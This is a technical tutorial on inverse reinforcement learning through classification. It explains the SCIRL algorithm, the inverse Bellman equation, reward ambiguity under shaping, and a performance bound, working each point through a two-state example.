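# Inverse reinforcement learning by classification and regression

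## Rewards, action values and classifiers that score actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. In the inverse problem, we might, for example, observe how a driver merges onto a busy motorway and try to find a reward that would make that way of merging the best one available.

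Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing partly because rewards are hard to design by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into traffic. The car should match the speed of the traffic and keep a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, but balancing these terms in a reward takes trial and error. A recording of a competent driver already reflects the balance. Stuart Russell posed the general problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

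How accurate the recovered reward must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong reward is good enough for imitating an agent if it helps to produce the right behaviour, but not for learning what the agent was trying to achieve.

One family of methods turns most of inverse reinforcement learning into classification, the task of assigning labels to inputs. Each recorded state is an input, and the action taken there is its correct label. A classifier learns to score every action in a given state. The methods then treat these scores as long-run action values and calculate a reward from them, although the classifier alone does not justify treating its scores this way.

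### States, actions and long-run values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$, a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the probabilities of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, which keeps the total finite over infinitely many steps.

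Most of what follows uses a small example with two states, L and R, and two deterministic actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. The expert, meaning the agent whose recorded actions are the data, moves in L and stays in R. An obvious guess for an observer who does not know the expert's reward is that the expert likes being in R, so the guessed reward is 1 for every step that begins in R and 0 for every step that begins in L.

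The value function of a policy is the expected discounted reward from a state onwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \pi\Big].$$

The action-value function, or Q-function, leaves the first action free and follows the policy after that. The two are tied together by the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s, \pi(s)).$$

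Under the guessed reward, an expert in R collects 1 at every step, so the value of R is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. An expert in L collects nothing now and is in R one step later, so the value of L is half of 2, or 1. The four action values follow.

| State and action | Next state | Guessed reward | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | L | 0 | 0.5 |
| L, move | R | 0 | 1 |
| R, stay | R | 1 | 2 |
| R, move | L | 1 | 1.5 |

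An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Its action values are written $Q^*$, and an agent behaves optimally if it picks an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. The agent need not plan ahead, because the action values already include future rewards. In the table, moving has the highest action value in L and staying has the highest in R, so the expert is optimal for the guessed reward.

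Since the Bellman equation is a sum, anyone can solve it for the reward instead of the value:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

This is the inverse Bellman equation, which requires no search or optimisation. For example, moving in R has an action value of 1.5 and the best value in L is 1, so the equation recovers the reward as 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. When the dynamics are known, a complete table of optimal action values corresponds to exactly one reward $r(s,a)$.

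Authors differ on what a reward may depend on. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let it depend on the state, the action and the next state. Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, notes that averaging over next states turns such a reward into an equivalent one on states and actions. Dropping the action too limits what the reward can express. Klein gives the example of a world with two states and the actions stay and switch, where no reward on states alone can express the policy of always switching. A constant reward makes that policy optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too.

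### The inverse problem and its empty answers

The inverse problem, then, is this: given the states, the actions, the discount, a record of the expert's behaviour and perhaps the dynamics, find a reward for which that behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Put that way, the problem has a useless solution. Let the reward be zero everywhere. Every policy then has value zero, no policy beats any other, and the expert is optimal along with everybody else. A constant reward $c$ fares no better, because every policy collects

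$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

from every state. With $c = 1$ and a discount of 0.5, all four action values in the example equal 2 and the expert's choices are ties.

Ng and Russell recognised from the start that a large set of rewards explains the same behaviour, and they called this degeneracy. They proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

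Degeneracy also makes success hard to measure. Klein describes two measures. The first is the gap, under the recovered reward, between the best achievable value and the expert's value. This gap can be estimated, but the zero reward scores perfectly on it. The second is how far a policy optimised for the recovered reward falls short of the expert under the expert's true reward. This is the quantity people care about, but nobody can compute it outside test problems because the true reward is unknown.

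### Classifiers that score actions

The expert's record can be treated, without reference to rewards, as a data set of pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, each a state and the action taken there. A multiclass classifier learns from $N$ such pairs to predict the expert's action in new states. Most classifiers use a score function $q(s,a)$, which assigns a number to every state and action, and predict the action with the highest score. Klein notes that decision trees are an exception, so the argument does not extend to them. Classification error is the probability, over states the expert visits, that the prediction differs from the expert's action. A classifier can reach zero error on its training pairs by memorising them and still do badly elsewhere, so the training objective must include more than accuracy on those pairs.

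A structured large-margin classifier, a design of Taskar and colleagues from 2005, is the one that matters most here. Suppose the score is linear, $q_w(s,a) = w^\top \psi(s,a)$, with $\psi$ a vector of features and $w$ the weights to learn. The loss is

$$J(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max_a \big(q_w(s_i,a) + \ell(s_i,a)\big) - q_w(s_i,a_i)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The term $q_w(s_i,a_i)$ is the score of the expert's action. The function $\ell$ is the margin, which in the simplest version is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other, so the maximum is over the expert's score and every other action's score plus 1. Because the maximum includes the expert's own action, the bracket is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the expert's action scores at least 1 more than every other action. The last term, with its constant $\lambda$, keeps the weights small.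 Without it, a classifier whose scores already rank the expert's actions first could meet any margin by multiplying those scores by a large number.

Some textbooks and papers write the same problem with slack variables. Each example gets a slack $\zeta_i$, the constraint is $q_w(s_i,a_i) + \zeta_i \ge \max_a (q_w(s_i,a) + \ell(s_i,a))$, and the objective is the average slack plus the penalty on the weights. At the optimum, each slack is the smallest value that satisfies its constraint, and substituting these values into the objective gives $J$.

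The maximum puts kinks in $J$, so training uses a subgradient, a stand-in for the gradient that also exists at kinks. If $a_i^*$ is the contender that wins the maximum, a subgradient is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[\psi(s_i,a_i^*) - \psi(s_i,a_i)\big] + \lambda w .$$

A gradient descent step shifts the weights towards the features of the expert's action and away from those of the highest-scoring alternative. Finding that alternative takes one pass through the list of actions.

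If all four scores in the example are zero, each bracket equals 1, so the penalty for a tie is the full margin. With the action values from the table as scores, every prediction is right, but each bracket is still 0.5 because the better action leads by only 0.5 in both states. Doubling these scores reduces the brackets to zero. The required lead of 1 is a convention about scale, and the size of a trained classifier's scores depends as much on $\lambda$ and that convention as on the expert.

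### The same rule, with less behind it

Put the two decision rules next to each other:

$$\text{classifier: } \arg\max_a\, q(s,a), \qquad \text{optimal agent: } \arg\max_a\, Q^*(s,a).$$

*Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* calls the classifier's score $q$ "curiously reminiscent" of the action value. With a good classifier of the expert's actions, choosing the action with the highest score gives the same choices as choosing the action with the highest expert action value $Q^*$. If $q$ were equal to $Q^*$, the inverse Bellman equation would give the reward, which would solve the inverse reinforcement learning problem.

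The data determine only the order of the actions within each state: move ranks above stay in L, and stay ranks above move in R. With more than two actions, they determine only which action ranks first. They do not determine the size of the gap between the scores, or how a score in L compares with a score in R. Classification does not require comparing scores across states, but the inverse Bellman equation does, because it subtracts the value of the next state from the value of an action in the current one.

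The cleanest case is a state offset, a number $b(s)$ added to the scores of all actions in state $s$. Every choice stays as it was. The reward from the inverse Bellman equation changes by

$$b(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s').$$

Adding 2 to both action values for L in the table gives scores of 2.5 for staying and 3 for moving, while the scores in R remain 2 and 1.5. The inverse Bellman equation then gives a reward of 1 for staying in L, 2 for moving out of L, 1 for staying in R and 0 for moving out of R. The original guess was 0, 0, 1 and 1, in the same order. An observer who saw only the new rewards might conclude that the expert prefers moving from L to R to staying in either state.

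Such a change is called potential-based shaping, and it comes from work on speeding up ordinary reinforcement learning with extra rewards. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition from $s$ to $s'$, for any function $\Phi$ on states. A state offset $b$ is the case $\Phi = -b$. Shaping preserves optimal behaviour because it adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, to the optimal value of every action in state $s$, so their ranking does not change. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, without further assumptions about the process, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive constant can alter the optimal policy.

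That guarantee holds only if the shaping term is recomputed when the dynamics change, because the term depends on where each action leads. This is easy to miss when the reward is a table over states and actions. Suppose the move action breaks in L and leaves the agent in L. Under the original guess, staying and moving now have the same value. Under the shaped table, moving still earns 2 and staying earns 1, so an agent trained on it would keep choosing the broken action. Recomputing the shaping term for the new dynamics lowers the 2 to 1 and restores the tie.

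Scores can also change in ways other than offsets without affecting the classifier's choices. If the score of moving in R drops from 1.5 to −10 and the rest of the table stays the same, the choices and the best value in each state do not change, but the recovered reward for moving in R falls from 1 to −10.5. The recovered reward had suggested indifference to the act of leaving and now suggests a severe penalty, with no new evidence. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe all the reward changes that keep the same actions optimal. The new value function can be any function $\Psi$ on states. For each optimal action in a state $s$, the new reward plus the discounted expected $\Psi$ of the next state must equal $\Psi(s)$. For every other action, this sum must be less than $\Psi(s)$, by any amount.

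The ambiguity would be smaller if the expert sometimes made errors that followed a predictable pattern. If the expert chooses at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially in the action values, the frequencies of the choices reveal how far apart those values are as well as their order. For closely related experts, who maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with the starting distribution and the dynamics fixed, the remaining ambiguity consists of potential-based shaping and changes to rewards on events that have probability zero. The offsets in the action values therefore remain undetermined even for these experts.

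Shaping can also turn the zero reward into one that varies between actions. Applying the offset of 2 in L to a reward that is zero everywhere gives 1 for staying in L, 2 for moving out of L, 0 for staying in R and −1 for moving out of R. These rewards express no preference between L and R, although they appear to favour R. From L, staying for ever is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and so is moving once and then staying in R, or moving back and forth for ever. A recovered reward can therefore vary between actions and still explain nothing. The test is whether its action values differ within a state.

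### Linear rewards and feature expectations

One way to bring the scores closer to real action values is to restrict the form they can take. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r_\theta(s) = \theta^\top\phi(s)$. In a driving task the features might encode the car's speed or its lane, and $\theta$ states how much each matters. Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, use rewards of this form, on states only. Substituting it into the definition of the action value, and taking the constant $\theta$ out of the expectation, gives

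$$Q^\pi_\theta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\theta^\top\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,a_0=a,\pi\Big] = \theta^\top \mu^\pi(s,a),$$

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,a_0=a,\pi\Big].$$

The feature expectation $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ is a vector that gives each feature's expected discounted sum when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. It depends on the dynamics and the policy but not on the reward. Each component is the action value the policy would have if that feature alone were the reward. Any method for estimating the action values of a fixed policy can therefore also estimate feature expectations.

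In the example, suppose the two features indicate being in L and being in R. An expert who is made to stay in L for one step is in L at times 0 and 1 and in R ever after, so the discounted feature totals are (1.5, 0.5). Moving from L gives (1, 1), staying in R gives (0, 2), and moving from R gives (0.5, 1.5). If we guess that only R is rewarded, the weights are $\theta = (0, 1)$. Multiplying each vector by these weights and summing gives 0.5, 1, 2 and 1.5, the action values in the table. The entries of each vector add up to 2, the total discounted time, so equal weights, which define a constant reward, again give every action the same value.

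With these vectors, a score of the form $\theta^\top\mu(s,a)$ cannot have an arbitrary offset in L, because the same two weights also determine the scores in R.

### One control problem for every guess

Feature expectations entered the field through a different and more demanding method. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert maximises a reward that is linear in known features. If the feature expectations of two policies are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, their values differ by at most $\lVert\theta\rVert\,\varepsilon$ for any weights $\theta$, including the unknown true ones. An imitator can therefore aim to match the expert's feature expectations without learning the true reward. Klein notes that the converse fails, because two policies can have very different feature expectations and be equally good,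 so matching is a stricter condition than the task requires.

Klein finds the same loop in most of the early algorithms:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectation and start from arbitrary weights.
2. Find an optimal policy for the current weights.
3. Estimate the feature expectation of that policy.
4. Adjust the weights to bring it closer to the expert's, and return to step 2 until the two are close enough.

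Step 2 requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward. This takes a simulator, access to the real system, or a large dataset that covers the results of actions the expert would never take. By contrast, estimating the expert's feature expectation only requires evaluating one fixed policy, with no search over policies. Klein, Geist and colleagues counted two earlier methods that avoid the loop. One applied only to problems where the controller can impose any dynamics, and the other still needed trajectories from a policy other than the expert's.

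Whether classification avoids the heavy computation depends on what is labelled. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) used the same structured large-margin loss to teach robots to plan routes, but they labelled whole decision problems with policies. Each training example is an entire map with features in each cell, and its label is the path a teacher drew across it. A path's score is its total reward under the current weights. Training requires the teacher's path to outscore every other path by a margin that grows with how much the other path differs from the teacher's, measured for instance by the number of cells it visits that the teacher's path does not.

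The maximum in the loss now runs over all policies. The two-state example has two actions per state but four deterministic policies, and a problem with twenty states and two actions has over a million, so listing them is impractical. Ratliff and colleagues instead find the strongest rival with a planner, which solves the decision problem with the margin added to the reward. The planner runs once per map at every subgradient step. This is practical when a fast planner such as A* search applies, as it does for routes on a map, and slow otherwise.

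An ordinary classifier, trained for comparison to predict the robot's next cell from local features and the distance and direction to the goal, was right between 70 and 85 per cent of the time, but the paths it produced matched the teacher's poorly. Small error rates add up along a path. If each step is right 80 per cent of the time and errors are independent, ten correct steps in a row happen about one time in nine. The comparison shows the weakness of only labelling states with actions, which is that the classifier has no information about where an action leads. It is limited evidence about classifiers in general, because it used a single type and its designers said they found good features hard to engineer.

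A classifier that labels states with actions has to maximise over only a handful of actions, but the dynamics must be accounted for separately. Structured classification (SCIRL) does this before training, by using the expert's feature expectations as the classifier's features. Cascaded classification and regression (CSI) first trains any score-based classifier, then applies the inverse Bellman equation to its scores.

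## Structured classification: expert feature expectations inside the classifier

A linear classifier needs a feature vector for each state-action pair $(s,a)$. For their algorithm, SCIRL (structured classification-based inverse reinforcement learning), Klein and colleagues chose the feature expectation $\mu^E(s,a)$ of the expert's policy. The classifier's score $\theta^\top\mu^E(s,a)$ is then also the expert's action value under the reward $R_\theta(s)=\theta^\top\phi(s)$. The action values and the reward share the weight vector $\theta$, as Arora and Doshi note in their survey, so training the classifier also determines the reward.

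### The algorithm

SCIRL has four steps:

1. Collect $N$ pairs $(s_i,a_i)$ of states and expert actions. The theory assumes that the states come from the expert's stationary distribution $\rho_E$, the share of time the expert spends in each state in the long run. A long recorded trajectory approximates this if the expert's behaviour soon stops depending on the starting state.
2. For each recorded state and every available action, including the ones the expert rejected, estimate the feature expectation. Call the estimate $\hat\mu^E(s_i,a)$.
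3. Train a classifier on the pairs with the score $\theta^\top\hat\mu^E(s,a)$.
4. Keep the weights $\theta$, discard the feature expectations and output the reward $R_\theta(s)=\theta^\top\phi(s)$.

Step 3 can use any classifier with a linear score. Klein and colleagues mention multi-class support vector machines but use the structured large-margin loss $J$, with $\hat\mu^E$ in place of the generic features $\psi$.

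For a recorded state $s$ and a rejected action $a$, a margin of 1 means

$$\theta^\top\big[\mu^E(s,\pi_E(s))-\mu^E(s,a)\big]\ \ge\ 1,$$

where $\pi_E(s)$ is the expert's action. The bracket is the difference that one deviation makes to the discounted feature totals if the expert takes over again straight afterwards.

In the two-state example, the exact feature expectations give these differences.

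| State | Expert's action | Rejected action | Expert's minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | move: (1, 1) | stay: (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| R | stay: (0, 2) | move: (0.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

The difference is the same in both states, since following the expert means half a discounted step less in L and half a discounted step more in R. Correct predictions therefore require $\tfrac12(\theta_R-\theta_L)>0$, so R must have a higher reward than L. A margin of 1 requires $\theta_R-\theta_L\ge 2$, and the smallest weights that achieve this are $\theta=(-1,1)$.

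With these weights the scores are −1 for staying in L, 0 for moving out of L, 2 for staying in R and 1 for moving out of R. These scores are real action values. For example, an expert that moves out of L collects −1 now and is in R, worth 2, one step later, so the move is worth −1 + ½ × 2 = 0. Applying the inverse Bellman equation to the scores gives −1 for both actions in L and 1 for both actions in R, the same reward as in step 4, but this step is unnecessary because the weights already give the reward.

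The recovered reward is twice the earlier guess of 0 for L and 1 for R, minus 1 at every step, so it ranks all policies in the same order. The negative reward in L is not evidence that the expert dislikes L. Rewards of 0 and 2 would meet the margin equally well, and the classifier chooses −1 and 1 only because their squares have a smaller sum. This choice also depends on how the features are scaled. If the second feature equals 2 in R instead of 1, the smallest weights become (−0.4, 0.8), and the rewards become −0.4 in L and 1.6 in R, which are both 0.6 higher than before but still 2 apart.

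The soft-margin loss $J$ gives the same weights when the penalty constant $\lambda$ is at most 0.5. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the weights, to (−0.1, 0.1) at $\lambda=5$, without changing their order.

### One policy evaluation

Only step 2 involves the dynamics, and it evaluates one fixed policy, the expert's. Training then updates the weights at every step but leaves the vectors $\hat\mu^E(s_i,a)$ unchanged, so SCIRL avoids the repeated policy optimisation in Abbeel and Ng's loop.

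Three kinds of input can supply feature expectations of the kind the theory assumes:

- Known dynamics, which allow an exact calculation.
- Recorded transitions in which the agent tries a variety of actions, from which a temporal-difference method can estimate the feature expectations.
- A simulator in which one can take any action in a recorded state and then let the expert's policy run.

For the exact calculation, let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action $a$ everywhere, $P_E$ the same matrix for the expert's policy, and $\Phi$ the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the states. Then

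$$\mu^E_a=\Phi+\gamma P_a\,(I-\gamma P_E)^{-1}\Phi .$$

The inverse matrix gives the expert's total discounted future visits to each state. In the example, its rows are (1, 1) for a start in L and (0, 2) for a start in R. Staying in L for one step and then following the expert gives (1, 0) + ½ × (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5), as in the table. Computing the inverse takes the most computation, but the same inverse is used for all features and actions, so the total computation is of the same order as evaluating one policy for one reward.

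Temporal-difference methods learn from the relation between the values of successive states, and they need neither complete trajectories nor a model. In *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning* (2011), Klein, Geist and Pietquin adapted one of them, least-squares temporal differences, to feature expectations as LSTD-μ. Each training example consists of a state, an action, the next state and the action the expert would choose there. The first action must sometimes differ from the expert's usual choice, which can be arranged by having the expert occasionally act at random. The second action must always be the one the expert would choose, so the expert must be available to choose actions in the states these deviations lead to. Klein carries over a known error bound for the least-squares method. One part of the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples.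 The other depends on how well the chosen approximation can represent the true feature expectations, and more data does not reduce it.

Simulator rollouts are the simplest option to explain, but they can be slow. Running $K$ rollouts for each of the $|A|$ actions in each of the $N$ recorded states requires $KN|A|$ rollouts in total. With 400 states, five actions and ten rollouts per state-action pair, that is 20,000 simulated trajectories, though none of them requires searching for a better policy.

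Klein gives some evidence that evaluating a policy takes less data than optimising one. Klein tested the older loop of Abbeel and Ng on a simulated pendulum, which the controller had to keep upright for up to 3,000 steps. One version of the loop estimated feature expectations with LSTD-μ from randomly chosen actions, and the other obtained nearly exact values from the simulator. Both versions learned their control policies from the same random data. They improved together as that data set grew, and Klein concluded that repeated policy optimisation was the bottleneck. On this one small problem, LSTD-μ needed no more data than the policy optimiser. How much less it needed is unclear, because the experiment could not distinguish their data needs when the data set was too small for the optimiser to work.

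Later work replaced the linear approximation with neural networks. In *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, Lee and colleagues (2019) use them to estimate feature expectations for settings that lack accurate simulators, such as health care.

SCIRL finds a reward without solving any control problems, but computing an optimal policy for that reward still requires solving one.

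### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem of Klein and colleagues concerns how close the expert comes to being optimal for the recovered reward. It does not compare the recovered reward with the true one. Let $V^*_\theta$ be the optimal value function under $R_\theta$ and $V^E_\theta$ the expert's value function under the same reward. Then

$$0\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^*_\theta(s)-V^E_\theta(s)\big]\ \le\ \frac{C_f}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar\varepsilon_Q+\varepsilon_c\,\frac{2\gamma\,\lVert R_\theta\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

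The middle quantity is the value gap, averaged over the states the expert visits. The classifier chooses $\pi_c(s)$, and $\varepsilon_c$ is its classification error. $\lVert R_\theta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute reward in any state.

The term $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ measures how errors in the feature expectations distort the scores. The error in one score is $\varepsilon_Q(s,a)=\theta^\top\big(\hat\mu^E(s,a)-\mu^E(s,a)\big)$, and

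$$\bar\varepsilon_Q=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\Big[\max_a\varepsilon_Q(s,a)-\min_a\varepsilon_Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Finally, $C_f$ is a coverage coefficient, which Klein and colleagues took from Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*. It compares the states that other policies can reach with the states the expert visits:

$$C_f=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t c(t),\qquad c(t)=\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t,\,s}\frac{(\rho_E^\top P_{\pi_1}\cdots P_{\pi_t})(s)}{\rho_E(s)} .$$

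The numerator is the probability of being in state $s$ after $t$ steps, starting from one of the expert's usual states and following any policies. If $c(3)=20$, some sequence of three policies makes some state twenty times as likely as it is in the expert's behaviour. The coefficient averages these factors over time, with less weight on later steps, and is never below 1.

### The proof

The proof first reduces the value gap, which involves whole futures, to the cost of single decisions. Define the Bellman residual of the expert's values as

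$$B(s)=\max_a Q^E_\theta(s,a)-V^E_\theta(s).$$

This is the most an agent could gain in state $s$ by deviating once from the expert's choice and then letting the expert continue. It is never negative, since the expert's own action is one of the options.

Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for $R_\theta$. The value gap in $s$ has two parts. An optimal agent may gain from its first action, by at most $B(s)$, and it may gain from acting better than the expert afterwards, which is the gap at the next state, discounted:

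$$V^*_\theta(s)-V^E_\theta(s)\ \le\ B(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\pi^*(s))\big[V^*_\theta(s')-V^E_\theta(s')\big].$$

Applying the inequality repeatedly to the gap on the right gives a discounted sum of residuals along the optimal agent's path. Klein and colleagues get the same result in one step, using a lemma from Munos about matrices whose inverses have no negative entries.

The residuals now sit on the wrong path, because the data describe the states that the expert visits and the sum runs over states that the optimal agent visits. The coverage coefficient converts one into the other. After $t$ steps the optimal agent is in any given state with at most $c(t)$ times the probability that $\rho_E$ assigns to it, so

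$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[V^*_\theta-V^E_\theta\big]\ \le\ \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t c(t)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[B]=\frac{C_f}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[B].$$

It remains to bound the average residual at the states the expert visits. Insert the classifier's choice $\pi_c(s)$ between the best action and the expert's:

$$B(s)=\Big[\max_a Q^E_\theta(s,a)-Q^E_\theta(s,\pi_c(s))\Big]+\Big[Q^E_\theta(s,\pi_c(s))-Q^E_\theta(s,\pi_E(s))\Big].$$

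The first bracket is the loss from choosing actions by their estimated scores. Each estimated score is the true action value plus $\varepsilon_Q(s,a)$, and the classifier picks the action with the highest estimated score. Another action's true value can therefore exceed that of the chosen action by at most the difference between their errors, which is no more than the largest error in the state minus the smallest. The average of this range over states is $\bar\varepsilon_Q$. An error that raises all scores in a state equally cancels out, so it does not add to this loss.

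The second bracket is zero wherever the classifier agrees with the expert. Where they disagree, both actions earn the same immediate reward because $R_\theta$ depends only on the state, so their values differ only in the discounted expected value of the next state. Every state's value is at most $\lVert R_\theta\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, so the difference is at most $2\gamma\lVert R_\theta\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying this bound by $\varepsilon_c$, the probability of disagreement, gives the last term of the theorem.

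In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) restate the result for rewards that also depend on the action. The immediate rewards no longer cancel, and the factor $\gamma$ disappears from the numerator.

### What makes the bound large

The bound grows quickly with the horizon, because the classification error comes with a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. A useful comparison is the gap that holds automatically. Two policies that start in the same state earn the same first reward and can differ by at most $2\lVert R_\theta\rVert_\infty$ at each later step, so no value gap exceeds $2\gamma\lVert R_\theta\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. Even with perfect feature expectations, the theorem improves on this only if

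$$C_f\,\varepsilon_c<1-\gamma .$$

At a discount of 0.9 and with the best possible coverage, the classifier's error rate must be below 10 per cent. At 0.99, the discount Piot and colleagues used in their experiments, the limit is 1 per cent. A coverage coefficient of 10 lowers that to 0.1 per cent.

Klein calls the feature-estimation term the least controllable in the bound. Accuracy on the expert's own actions is not enough, because $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ compares the errors of all actions in a state, and the actions the expert rejected have the least data. Errors can also add up across features. The driving problem on which Klein and colleagues tested SCIRL has 729 features, and an error of 0.01 in each could, in the worst case, shift a score by about seven times the largest reward. The classification error can be checked directly by comparing predictions with held-out expert actions, but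 checking $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ requires the true feature expectations, which are the quantities being estimated.

The two errors are also connected. The classifier can only produce scores that the estimated feature expectations allow, so poor reward features raise $\varepsilon_c$ no matter how long it trains. If L and R shared a single feature equal to 1, every feature expectation in the example would be 2 and no weight could separate the actions. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this dependency but expect it to cause little trouble when the reward features are well chosen.

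### Uniqueness and the zero reward

Klein and colleagues conclude, as a corollary of the theorem, that with the true feature expectations and a perfect classifier, the expert's policy is the only optimal policy for the recovered reward. The inequality by itself implies only that, with both errors at zero and finite coverage, the value gap is zero in the states the expert visits. The expert's policy is therefore optimal there, though other policies may be too.

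Klein's thesis separately proves that the expert's policy is the only optimal one. Any optimal policy must choose, in every state, an action with the highest $Q^E_\theta$. These action values are the classifier's scores, so the classifier chooses the action with the highest value, and when its error is zero, that is the expert's action. The proof takes for granted that only one action has the highest score. If two actions tie and the classifier happens to break the tie in the expert's favour, its error is still zero, but the other action is also optimal.

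The gap disappears if the inequalities are strict, with $Q^E_\theta(s,\pi_E(s))>Q^E_\theta(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and every other action $a$. Any single deviation from the expert then lowers the value, so the expert's values satisfy the Bellman equation for an optimal policy, and the expert's action is the only best one in each state. Large-margin training makes the inequalities strict wherever it reaches its margin. They must also hold in every state, which an average error of zero under $\rho_E$ does not guarantee because it places no requirement on states that the expert never visits.

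The optimal policy is unique here, but the reward is not. In the example, every pair of weights with $\theta_R>\theta_L$ makes the expert uniquely optimal.

A more basic objection is that the zero reward, $\theta=0$, also satisfies the inequality, whatever the errors are. Since that reward is useless, satisfying the bound seems poor evidence that a reward is good.

Klein and colleagues reply that the weights come from the classifier, and that training it discourages zero weights. With zero weights all actions tie, and a classifier that breaks ties at random is wrong with probability $(|A|-1)/|A|$, which is 50 per cent with two actions and 80 per cent with five. They call this the worst possible error, but a classifier can do worse than guessing. Weights of (1, −1) in the example would get every action wrong. The reply doesn't depend on guessing being the worst case, because training searches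 for weights that do better than guessing.

The same reply applies to constant rewards and to any other reward under which the expert's actions tie with the alternatives. In SCIRL with exact feature expectations, the difference between two actions' scores equals the difference between their values under the recovered reward. If the classifier reaches a positive margin, the recovered reward therefore ranks the expert's action strictly above the alternatives, as the zero reward cannot, at least in the states the classifier trained on.

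Training can still produce zero weights when the features provide no useful information. With two actions, the loss $J$ is minimized at zero weights if the expert's actions and the rejected ones have the same feature expectations on average over the data. Training then returns the zero reward, but the failure is visible because the classification error is no better than guessing.

### States the expert never visits

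The theorem gives no guarantee in the two-state example, even though the feature expectations are exact, the classifier makes no mistakes, and the expert is uniquely optimal for the recovered reward. This is because the theorem's coverage coefficient is infinite. The expert ends up in R and stays there, so $\rho_E$ gives R probability 1 and L probability 0. A policy that moves in R reaches L after one step with probability 1. The ratio in $c(1)$ is then 1 divided by 0, which Munos's definition sets to infinity, and the theorem's right-hand side becomes infinity times zero.

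Infinite coefficients are common in problems of this kind. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) gives deterministic dynamics as an example and calls the possibility of an infinite coefficient a severe limitation. But some deterministic problems have finite coefficients. Munos describes ones in which every policy permutes the states, so the coefficient for a uniform distribution is 1. Munos also notes that the coefficient is finite if the reference distribution gives every state positive probability. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer can often choose such a distribution, but SCIRL's theorem uses the expert's, which may give bad states zero probability because a competent expert avoids them.

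The coefficient guards against a real failure, as adding a third state shows. Suppose L has an extra action leading to a state J that has no exit, and the expert's data contain only R. The classifier compares staying in R with moving to L and letting the expert return to R. Neither future includes J, so the data put no limit on J's reward. With rewards of 0, 1 and 9 for L, R and J, the classifier predicts the expert's action in R perfectly, since staying forever is worth 2 and visiting L once is worth 1.5. But going from R to L and on to J is worth 1 + 0 + 9 × (¼ + ⅛ + …) = 5.5. The expert is therefore far from optimal for this reward, even though both error terms are zero because they only count R. A penalty on the size of the weights would leave J's reward at zero, but the theorem has to hold for any linear classifier.

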